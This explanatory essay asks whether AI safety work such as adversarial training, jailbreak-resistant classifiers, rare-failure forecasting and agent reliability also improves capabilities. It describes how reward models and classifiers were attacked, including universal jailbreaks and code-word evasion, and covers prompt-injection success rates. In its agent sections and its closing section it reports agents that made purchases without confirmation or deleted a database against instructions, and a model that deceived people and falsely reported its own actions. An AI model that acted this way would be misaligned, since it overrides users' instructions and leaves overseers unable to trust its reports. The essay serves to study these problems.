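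$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$R_1$ is the score from the target, the reward model under attack, and $R_2$ is the score from a second reward model. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to an ordinary chatbot's answers to the same prompt, and $C$ is large enough to make the second case always worse than the first. Suppose $\lambda=10$ and the threshold is 0. An answer that both models score 1 gives the attacker a reward of $1-10=-9$, while an answer that the target scores 1 and the second model scores $-2$ gives it $1+20=21$. This rewards the attacker for finding answers that only the target scores highly, and these are usually bad.

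The attack produced answers that three leading reward models scored higher than the ordinary ones, but human judges agreed that these answers were worse in 79% to 100% of cases. One reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, and another to answers with no punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues then labelled about 1,000 of these answers as worse than ordinary ones, added them to the training data and retrained the reward model. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked. They used the retrained reward model to train a chatbot with 8 billion parameters, which stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as one trained with ordinary methods.

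Training on adversarial answers extended useful training much more than it improved the chatbot's best answers. In a simulation with a known measure of quality, the chatbot's peak quality was only slightly higher. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Accuracy rose about three points on difficult chat and one on reasoning, but fell one on easy chat. The whole process took three times as much computing as ordinary training, and using many more than 1,000 adversarial answers made the final chatbot worse.

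The method adds little for a developer who can tell when a chatbot's answers start getting worse, because that developer can stop training then. It is more valuable to a developer who can't tell or who wants to train for longer.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several kinds of attack when training reward models. An AI judge compared the original chatbot with one trained using the reward model most strongly hardened against these attacks. It preferred the newly trained chatbot's answers in 57.7% of comparisons and the original's in 37.3%. Chatbots trained with hardened reward models also changed less from the original than those trained with an ordinary one. These results are encouraging, but an AI judge's preference is weaker evidence of general capability than a test of mathematics or coding.

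### Training an attacker and a defender together

A developer can also train a chatbot against an attacker that keeps adapting. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both roles. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to get past the defences, or a harmless one to look suspicious, and the defender answers the rewritten request. A separate classifier determines which role wins.

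The defender earns reward for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Half of the starting requests are harmless, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues also mixed in 30,000 ordinary examples based on the model's earlier answers, to preserve its conversational ability.

The table compares self-play with training on a fixed set of requests, both of which include the ordinary examples. "Harmful answers" is the share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded. "Chat score" is the share of comparisons with GPT-4o that the model won, as judged by an AI and corrected for length.

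| Model | Harmful answers: original | Harmful answers: fixed requests | Harmful answers: self-play | Chat score: original | Chat score: fixed requests | Chat score: self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 21.1% | 22.0% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 33.4% | 35.6% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 24.7% | 22.6% | 21.4% |

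Self-play made every model safer than training on fixed requests did. It also raised the chat scores of all three Qwen models above the originals, but only the 14-billion-parameter model scored higher with self-play than with fixed requests. The other two Qwen models scored lower, and the Llama model lost more than three points.

The ordinary examples were the main protection for the chat scores. Without them, self-play lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 36.9% to 21.0%, and training on fixed requests lowered it to 22.5%.

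Liu and colleagues also tested latent adversarial training, which computes attacks on a model's internal signals instead of writing them in words. It stopped nearly all harmful answers, but it also cut the Llama model's response rate on a set of harmless requests that look dangerous from 92% to 0.4%. With self-play instead, the model answered about 95% of them. This is a single comparison, but it matches results in images, where training on computed attacks often reduces ordinary performance.

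In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) used separate models for the attacker and the defender. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks can't be a safe defender. They also object to rewarding the attacker whenever the defender fails, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their attacker instead has to get the defender to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

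They report that the defender became both more helpful and harder to attack, and that Qwen2.5-7B kept or improved its accuracy on general tests. However, the training also rewarded the defender for giving more helpful answers to harmless requests, so any gain in usefulness may have come from that reward and not from the attacks.

### Does it matter where a hard example comes from?

Whether a person or a machine wrote an example is a poor guide to whether training on it will improve a model in general. Kaushik and colleagues trained models on questions that people had written in natural English, and this often made the models worse. Training on the machine-found bad answers that Bukharin and colleagues used made a reward model slightly better at judging reasoning.

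The content of the examples is a better guide to whether training on them will improve a model in general. The clearest general gain in these studies was in numerical reasoning. It appeared in both ANLI and the question-answering study, and both sets of adversarial examples included many about numbers. A chatbot can learn much less from disguised requests for weapon instructions. It can learn to recognise the disguises, but the correct response is usually a refusal, which it can already write.

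The proportion of adversarial examples also matters. RoBERTa kept its scores on ordinary tests when ANLI was only part of its training data, and the self-play chatbots kept most of theirs when they were also trained on ordinary conversation.

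## Is detecting failures less reusable than changing the model?

A detector that only screens a finished model's answers doesn't change the model's abilities, but it can still make an AI system more capable if it catches ordinary mistakes. Such detectors have made AI systems better at mathematics and programming, in some cases without any change to the model. Detectors of narrow harms, such as instructions for making weapons, are a good choice for a researcher who wants to avoid technical spillover.

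### What a detector can change

Training a model to avoid one failure can improve its other answers too, as with the chatbot that learned to keep track of units. A detector only scores each request or answer. When the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the answer, asks a person to check it, or sends the request to another model. Users get all other answers unchanged.

Suppose the detector flags a share $q$ of requests. On those requests the main model would succeed at a rate $S_{\text{main}}$, and whatever replaces its answer succeeds at a rate $S_{\text{sub}}$. The overall success rate changes by

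$$\Delta S=q\,(S_{\text{sub}}-S_{\text{main}})$$

If the detector flags 2% of requests, and the substitute succeeds on 60% of those where the main model would have succeeded on 70%, the overall success rate falls by 0.2 percentage points. The substitute is usually a refusal or a weaker model, so a detector used this way tends to lower the average success rate slightly.

A developer can also use a detector to make the model try again. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, and a detector rejects 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If the model makes independent attempts until the detector accepts one, the share of accepted answers that are right is

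$$\frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.2}\approx 0.87$$

The system is now right 87% of the time, although the model's parameters haven't changed. The argument for detectors therefore holds for the model but not always for the system built around it.

### Anomaly detection

Hendrycks and Woodside argued for detectors in their assessment of anomaly detection, the search for inputs unlike a model's training data. An example is a photograph of a species missing from an image classifier's training set. A system can send such inputs to a person or fall back on a cautious default.

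Hendrycks and Woodside expected little spillover, mainly because most of the methods only extract a score from a fixed model. Other methods retrain the model so that unusual inputs stand out more clearly in its internal signals. They judged that these methods would also do little for general capabilities, but gave no measurements.

They did have data on the opposite question, whether capability progress improves detection. They plotted various methods' ImageNet accuracy against how well each method detected anomalies. More accurate methods tended to detect anomalies better, but the trend line reached an AUROC of only about 88% at perfect accuracy.

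AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve shows, for every possible threshold, what share of anomalies a detector catches and what share of ordinary inputs it flags by mistake. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly $a$ gets a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen ordinary input $o$, with ties counting as half:

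$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr\big(s(a)>s(o)\big)+\tfrac12\Pr\big(s(a)=s(o)\big)$$

Suppose three anomalies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two ordinary inputs score 0.5 and 0.2. The anomaly has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A detector with an AUROC of 88% can still catch only about a quarter of anomalies when its threshold is strict enough to flag just 1% of ordinary inputs. This estimate assumes that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. AUROC is also an average over typical anomalies, so it doesn't measure how well a detector handles inputs that an attacker has chosen.

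The plot suggests that better image models won't solve anomaly detection by themselves, though extending a trend line to perfect accuracy gives only a rough estimate. Some ways of improving models make detection worse. Hendrycks and Woodside give the example of mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) measured how a strict detector affects ordinary output. The researchers, mainly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, chose a task in which people can easily recognise a failure. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one, which must not introduce any injury to a character.

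After adapting the story generator to fan fiction, the researchers left it unchanged and trained a separate 304-million-parameter classifier to score its sentences for injury. If a sentence scored above the threshold, the generator produced another, up to 100 times.

To choose the threshold, they had people compare filtered and unfiltered sentences, where a 50% preference rate means equal quality. They took the strictest threshold that still left them confident the rate was above 48%. This threshold was about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the filter accepted only sentences with an injury score close to zero.

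They also ran three rounds of adversarial training on the classifier. In the first, people wrote sentences that described injuries but got low scores. In the second, GPT-3 reworded those sentences. In the third, people had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements. The table shows how each version did on about 100,000 new story excerpts, of which 2,447 contained injuries.

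| Classifier | Injuries missed | Harmless excerpts rejected | Preference for filtered sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| After round one | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| After round two | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| After round three | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

About one excerpt in 41 contained an injury, compared with about one in 37,000 of those the final classifier accepted. Quality was at most slightly lower, and the main drawback was extra computing. The filter rejected 50% to 60% of the generator's sentences, so the system had to write at least two for every one it used.

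The strict threshold accounts for most of this reliability. Adversarial training made no visible difference on ordinary stories, though two or three misses are too few to reveal a small difference. The training did slow down attackers. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 to fool the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes.

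The filter made the stories safer without improving their quality, so it would not have helped a developer who wanted a model that wrote better. The strict threshold also suits stories unusually well, because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. On a question with only one right answer, a filter that rejected a quarter of correct answers would often leave the user with no answer. Ziegler and colleagues say that others would need to test whether their result holds for open-ended writing in general.

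### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has taken the same idea much further. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to stop Anthropic's Claude models from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of what the classifiers should allow and block. It allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not advice on purifying restricted chemicals.

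A language model writes harmless and harmful examples to fit the rules. The developers then translate, reword and disguise these examples to make more, and train the classifiers on them all. One classifier screens the user's request, and another screens the answer as Claude writes it, so the system can stop it partway through.

Sharma and colleagues built two versions. In a bounty programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get the prototype to answer ten questions about weapons. None of their reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

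The later version dealt only with chemical weapons. In automated tests, Claude blocked 95% of attacks when the classifiers were on and 14% when they were off. The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude. This version did not go through the bounty programme, so its resistance to human attackers is less certain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one person found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions, in a bounty programme on the first generation of classifiers.

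Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, improved the design in three steps. They began by having one classifier read the request and the answer together, because attackers had got Claude to answer in code words that looked innocent by themselves. Next they added a cheaper classifier to screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. Finally, they replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to signals that Claude already computes as it writes:

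$$p_t=\sigma\big(W^{\top}\psi_t+b\big)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of Claude's internal signals at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability of harm. The probe needs little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for even a small separate classifier.

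The table shows what each step achieved. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The second column counts only the computing the safeguards add, with the first-generation design set to 100.

| System | Added computing | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
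| Request and answer read together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The evidence that it resists attacks better than the first-generation design is weaker than the evidence that it uses less computing. If it were no better at resisting attacks, attackers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious vulnerability in that many attempts. Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system in 1,736 hours of testing, although experts outside the bounty programme had found some for the two-stage version without the probe.

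### The same model with and without detectors

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had classifiers that flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and handed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of approved users, was the same model with some of these safeguards lifted. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no handover, and that in those sessions Fable and Mythos performed effectively the same. As the argument for detectors predicts, adding the classifiers did not make the model any better at its other work.

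More than 1,000 hours of bounty testing produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic achieved this partly by setting the classifiers to flag many requests that were probably harmless. Later updates show how hard it is to avoid both missing attacks and flagging harmless requests. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic trained a new one that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

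The number of wrongly flagged requests then fell. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten constitution cut handovers on biology by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because Anthropic had started to let users search for software vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic said the safeguards were just as robust.

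Some of this progress came from better classifiers and some from looser rules, and the published figures don't separate the two. Either way, the updates produced commercial spillover by giving more users access to abilities that the model already had.

### When a detector becomes part of training

Developers can use a detector's outputs as rewards in training. When the detector detects harmful answers, this training mainly makes the model safer. In Liu and colleagues' self-play experiments, a harm classifier helped determine the reward, and the four models' chat scores changed by between −3.3 and +1.5 percentage points.

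Detectors of mathematical errors have had clearer effects on ability. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to score each step of a solution by how likely it was to lead to the right answer, then used the scores as rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter model. That second model's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on school word problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems.

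Developers can also use detectors to filter training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models knew less about that subject and were hard to retrain in it, while their other abilities stayed about the same.

Filtering for general quality, by contrast, can make a model more capable. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used a classifier to keep only web pages with educational value. Training on those pages instead of the wider collection raised a small model's score from 33% to 37% on a broad knowledge test and from 46% to 57% on a science test. This is not a case of spillover, because the classifier came from capabilities research.

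Critics are detectors that explain what is wrong. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) built CriticGPT to find errors in ChatGPT's code. Their safety aim was to help people supervise models whose work is becoming too hard to check. Contractors inserted bugs into code and described them, so the researchers had known errors to train the critic on. For errors ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred the critic's comments to those of human reviewers 63% of the time, although the critic also reported some bugs that didn't exist.

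Ngo cites the hundreds of errors that CriticGPT found in "flawless" ChatGPT training data. A developer could correct such data and train a better chatbot on it. But McAleese and colleagues measured only how well CriticGPT found errors, so their results don't show how much a chatbot would improve.

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), other researchers had a critic comment on a programming model's attempts so that the model could revise them. In the best case, several rounds of comments and revisions more than doubled the share of problems solved, without changing the programming model itself.

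### Narrow harms and general errors

These cases suggest that what a detector looks for matters more than whether anyone uses it in training. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) helps test this because it combines a fixed model with a detector of general errors. The model wrote 1,860 solutions to each competition mathematics problem, and a detector of faulty steps was used to choose one. The chosen solution was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The paper presents checking each step as an alignment method that improves performance instead of reducing it.

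The table sorts the main cases by what the detector looked for and by whether it was used in training.

| | Model left unchanged | Detector used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow harm | Injury filter: 49% preference, where 50% is parity. Fable's classifiers: same performance when they don't fire | Self-play: chat scores changed by −3.3 to +1.5 points. Weapons text removed: other abilities about the same |
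| General errors or quality | Choosing among solutions: 78.2%, against 69.6% | Rewarding correct steps: 77.9% to 84.1%. Keeping educational pages: 33% to 37% |

The gains are in the bottom row, not in the right-hand column, where they would be if training were what made a detector reusable. The table covers only a handful of cases with different tests, and researchers are more likely to publish methods that worked, so it can't show how large the difference usually is.

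The pattern is also to be expected because a detector that can tell right answers from wrong ones across many subjects contains much more information that a model could use to improve than a detector of malicious software does. Anthropic intends its cybersecurity classifiers to block ransomware and spyware but to allow debugging, secure coding and the repair of known flaws. A model rewarded for writing code they allow would learn to avoid writing ransomware, but it would get the same reward whether or not its harmless programs worked.

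Some detectors are harder to classify. An anomaly detector works on every subject, but it only flags unusual inputs and doesn't supply the right answers. A developer might still use one to choose unusual images for people to label, then train a better model on the labels. Hardened reward models judge answers of all kinds, but their benefits for general ability have been small or uncertain. Hendrycks and Woodside also worried that lie detectors, like the methods for eliciting latent knowledge on Ngo's list, could help developers get more advanced behaviour from a model.

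The method behind a narrow detector can also have wider uses. The formula for the linear probe would be the same if the label were "this program will fail" instead of "this answer is harmful", though the probe would work only if Claude's internal signals contained that information. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making Claude more robust by using the classifiers' signals to influence its choice of words as it writes. They haven't built such a system or tested the probes on ordinary errors. If the probes work on ordinary errors, research on blocking weapons requests will have given developers a way to find such errors with very little compute.

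## Do commercial developers already pay to fix rare failures?

Developers already pay to fix some rare failures, especially those that ruin long jobs, alarm customers or attract regulators. They have less reason to fix failures that hurt outsiders, that nobody notices, or that would do more damage than a company could pay for. Most of this spending makes products easier to release without making models more capable. The main exception is work on making AI agents succeed every time, which often does both.

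The case for low spillover depends on the assumption that companies judge their models by average scores and so have little use for work on rare failures. That assumption weakens as companies handle more requests and give their models longer tasks.

### How scale makes rare failures common

A failure that affects one request in 100,000 barely changes a chatbot's average success rate. At a company with 1,000 requests a day, it would happen about once every 100 days, and the company might never hear of it. At a company with a billion requests a day, it would happen 10,000 times a day. The average success rate would be the same, but each failure could lead to a complaint, a lawsuit or a news story.

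Long jobs have a stronger effect, because a failure that is rare at each step can be common across whole jobs, as in the earlier example of an agent with a 10,000-step job. If an agent gets each step right with probability $s$, and any mistake ruins the job, it completes a job of $n$ steps with probability $s^n$. The table shows this probability for jobs of different lengths.

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
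|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising an AI agent's success rate per step from 99.9% to 99.99% is a gain of 0.09 percentage points, which most benchmarks would fail to detect. It also raises the share of 1,000-step jobs that the agent completes from 37% to 90%. A company that sells finished jobs therefore has an ordinary commercial reason to fix rare mistakes.

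The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent can't repair them. An agent that makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 but corrects nine out of ten does as well as one that makes a mistake on one step in 10,000 and corrects none. So a developer who wants reliable agents can remove rare mistakes one by one, or can make the model better at noticing when something has gone wrong, a general ability that is useful on almost any task.

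### Forecasting failures that small tests miss

A company can only decide to fix a rare failure before release if it knows the failure will happen. Safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to predict from a small test how bad the worst query in a much larger set will be.

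Angell and colleagues found that a query that usually gets a refusal may still get a harmful answer if someone repeats it often enough. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer on each try the query's elicitation probability. A tester can measure this probability even when no query in the test has produced a harmful answer.

Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for large $n$, a transformed version of $p_n$ should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of $n$:

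$$-\log(-\log p_n)\approx c\log n+d$$

Jones and colleagues fit $c$ and $d$ to the ten highest-risk queries in the test and then extend the line.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has at least a $10^{-6}$ chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-4}$ chance. A tenfold increase in queries has reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If this trend continues, two more tenfold increases would reduce it to about 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst query in 100,000 would then produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, even though the tester may never have seen one.

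To check the method, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the chance that Claude models would give one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate this from the models' word probabilities without generating thousands of answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

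Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten, but some missed by far more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safe to release.

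Risk can also build up across queries, as it does across the steps of a long job. Jones and colleagues found cases where no single query worked reliably, but an attacker could succeed by sending enough different ones.

The tests covered deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the evaluation, so a forecast for a billion queries would extrapolate much further than anyone has checked. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, which is false if an attacker studies the model and changes tactics.

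Any spillover from this work is mainly commercial. A company can use a forecast to decide which failures to fix before release, but the forecast doesn't change the model. The mathematics would apply equally well to rare correct answers, such as estimating whether a model would solve a hard problem in 100,000 tries, but that would only measure an ability the model already had.

### Measuring whether agents succeed every time

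Researchers who test agents increasingly run each task several times. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $\rho$, and its attempts are independent, then over $k$ attempts

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-\rho)^k,\qquad \text{pass}^k=\rho^k$$

The first is the chance of succeeding at least once, and the second is the chance of succeeding every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats average success as a measure of capability and success in every run as a measure of reliability.

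Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one always succeeds at 60% of its tasks and always fails at the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of success at every task. Over 20 attempts at each task, the first succeeds every time on 60% of tasks. The second succeeds at least once on practically all of them, but every time on only about 0.004%. A customer can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but will have to check everything the second one does.

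Current agents often resemble the second. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. The table shows some of the widest gaps.

| Model | At least one success in 20 | Success every time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

The estimates in the right-hand column are slightly high. GPT-5.2 actually succeeded in all 20 attempts on 44 tasks, or 8.7%. Claude Opus 5 was the most reliable model, with 47.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 46.9%. GPT-6 Astra ranked only fifth on average success, so a customer who chose by the average would have passed over one of the two most reliable models.

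Other tests give similar results with fewer attempts. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests programming agents, scores fall by a factor of two to three when an agent has to succeed in all three attempts instead of just one. Some low scores, though, reflect a lack of ability rather than inconsistency. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash got 54% of one group of tasks right at least once and 31% right in all three attempts, but it never succeeded on another group of 18 tasks.

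In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 to see how reliability has changed over time. They used 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Their 12 measures covered whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes, predicts when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids serious harm.

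One of these measures scores consistency separately from accuracy. If $\hat p$ is the share of five runs in which the agent succeeded, its consistency on that task is $(2\hat p-1)^2$. An agent that succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five counts as perfectly consistent, with a score of 1. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An agent can therefore become more accurate without becoming more consistent.

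Over 24 months, accuracy rose a great deal but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the assistant tasks. The models became better at estimating their own chance of success and broke fewer rules. Rabanser and colleagues take this as a sign that developers trained for those things. Consistency hardly improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

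Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and treat it as a separate requirement, because an average can hide catastrophic harm. Their tests included no attackers and, with only 26 customer service tasks, could easily have missed rare disasters.

Among the commercial examples, work on consistency has the clearest technical spillover. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the gap between succeeding once and usually succeeding reveals solutions that an agent can produce, but not consistently. Developers can use reinforcement learning to make those solutions more common. Kimi-K3 found a solution to 94% of the business tasks, so training it to find them every time would also greatly raise its average score. According to the paper, however, success over many attempts neither predicts nor limits what such training can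 achieve.

This kind of reliability work is close to ordinary capabilities research, but work on preventing dangerous actions may not have the same benefit. An agent could complete far more of its jobs and still delete a customer's database in one of every 10,000.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the clearest evidence that a good average isn't enough for a commercial product. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. But the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, once while a pupil was still crossing the road. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025.

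Waymo has acted quickly on other rare failures. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that one empty car drove into floodwater on 20 April 2026. Waymo restricted its cars' operation in bad weather the same day and later recalled 3,791 of them. Its cars then drove onto closed sections of motorway in at least 13 incidents. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped motorway driving while it worked on a fix, and recalled 3,871 cars.

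These decisions cost Waymo business, but paying for a fix doesn't guarantee it works. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator began investigating whether the school bus update had failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said every car had it. Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

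The spillover from these fixes is commercial, since they help Waymo keep its permits and reputation as it expands to new cities. Restricting where the cars may drive adds no ability, and teaching them to stop for school buses adds a skill that is useful in only one application. Methods for finding rare road hazards might also help makers of other robots, but these recalls include no example of that.

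### Agents that can send email and spend money

An AI model that only answers questions can give a bad answer when an attacker fools it. A fooled agent with access to a user's email and bank card can also forward private documents or buy something. The more accounts a company wants its agents to use, the more it has to gain from stopping prompt injection.

In the 2026 competition on indirect prompt injection, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant model. At that rate, a malicious email sent to 10,000 agents would work on about 50 of them. The competition used skilled attackers and invented scenarios, so real rates could be much higher or lower, but an attacker who can send messages almost for free doesn't need a high success rate.

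OpenAI has used prompt injection attacks in training its main models, which is good evidence that a leading developer considers the problem worth paying to fix. The work has at least a commercial benefit, because customers have more reason to trust an agent with their accounts if it resists these attacks. It is hard to tell whether training against the attacks also made the models more capable, since the same training also aimed to improve capability.

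Agents can also misuse accounts when no attacker is involved. Rabanser and colleagues cite Operator, an early OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a programming assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They also cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

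How much customers will pay to remove rare failures depends on whether someone checks the AI's work. Programming assistants became popular while they were still unreliable because programmers review the code before using it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person.

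### Users in mental distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published figures on a failure that is rare as a share of use but affects many people. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal plans or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is over a million people a week (Çelebi, 2025, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*). OpenAI also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, or more than half a million people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

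Only 0.05% of ChatGPT messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts, so handling them better could hardly change the model's average performance. OpenAI still worked with more than 170 mental health clinicians and retrained its main model. It estimates that answers falling short of its rules became 65% to 80% less common in mental health conversations.

OpenAI could not rely on average performance to measure this, so it chose difficult conversations that were likely to produce bad answers. On those about suicide and self-harm, the new version of GPT-5 followed the rules 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version. These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, where most conversations are easier. The right answer was also sometimes unclear, since clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of the answers they judged.

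Rare conversations are also hard to count. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the messages that show suicidal thoughts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. Because just 0.05% of messages are real cases, about two thirds of its flags will be false alarms. So a small change in the detector can greatly change the estimated number of people at risk.

A later update, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), gives direct evidence on spillover. It describes giving ChatGPT short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. On GPT-5.5 Instant, the share of safe responses in difficult tests rose by 39% for self-harm and 52% for harm to others. In everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes.

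Safer handling of these conversations therefore has a commercial benefit, because it makes ChatGPT easier to defend to parents, courts and regulators. But it didn't noticeably improve ordinary answers.

### Models that companies held back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed for complex work with little human help. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

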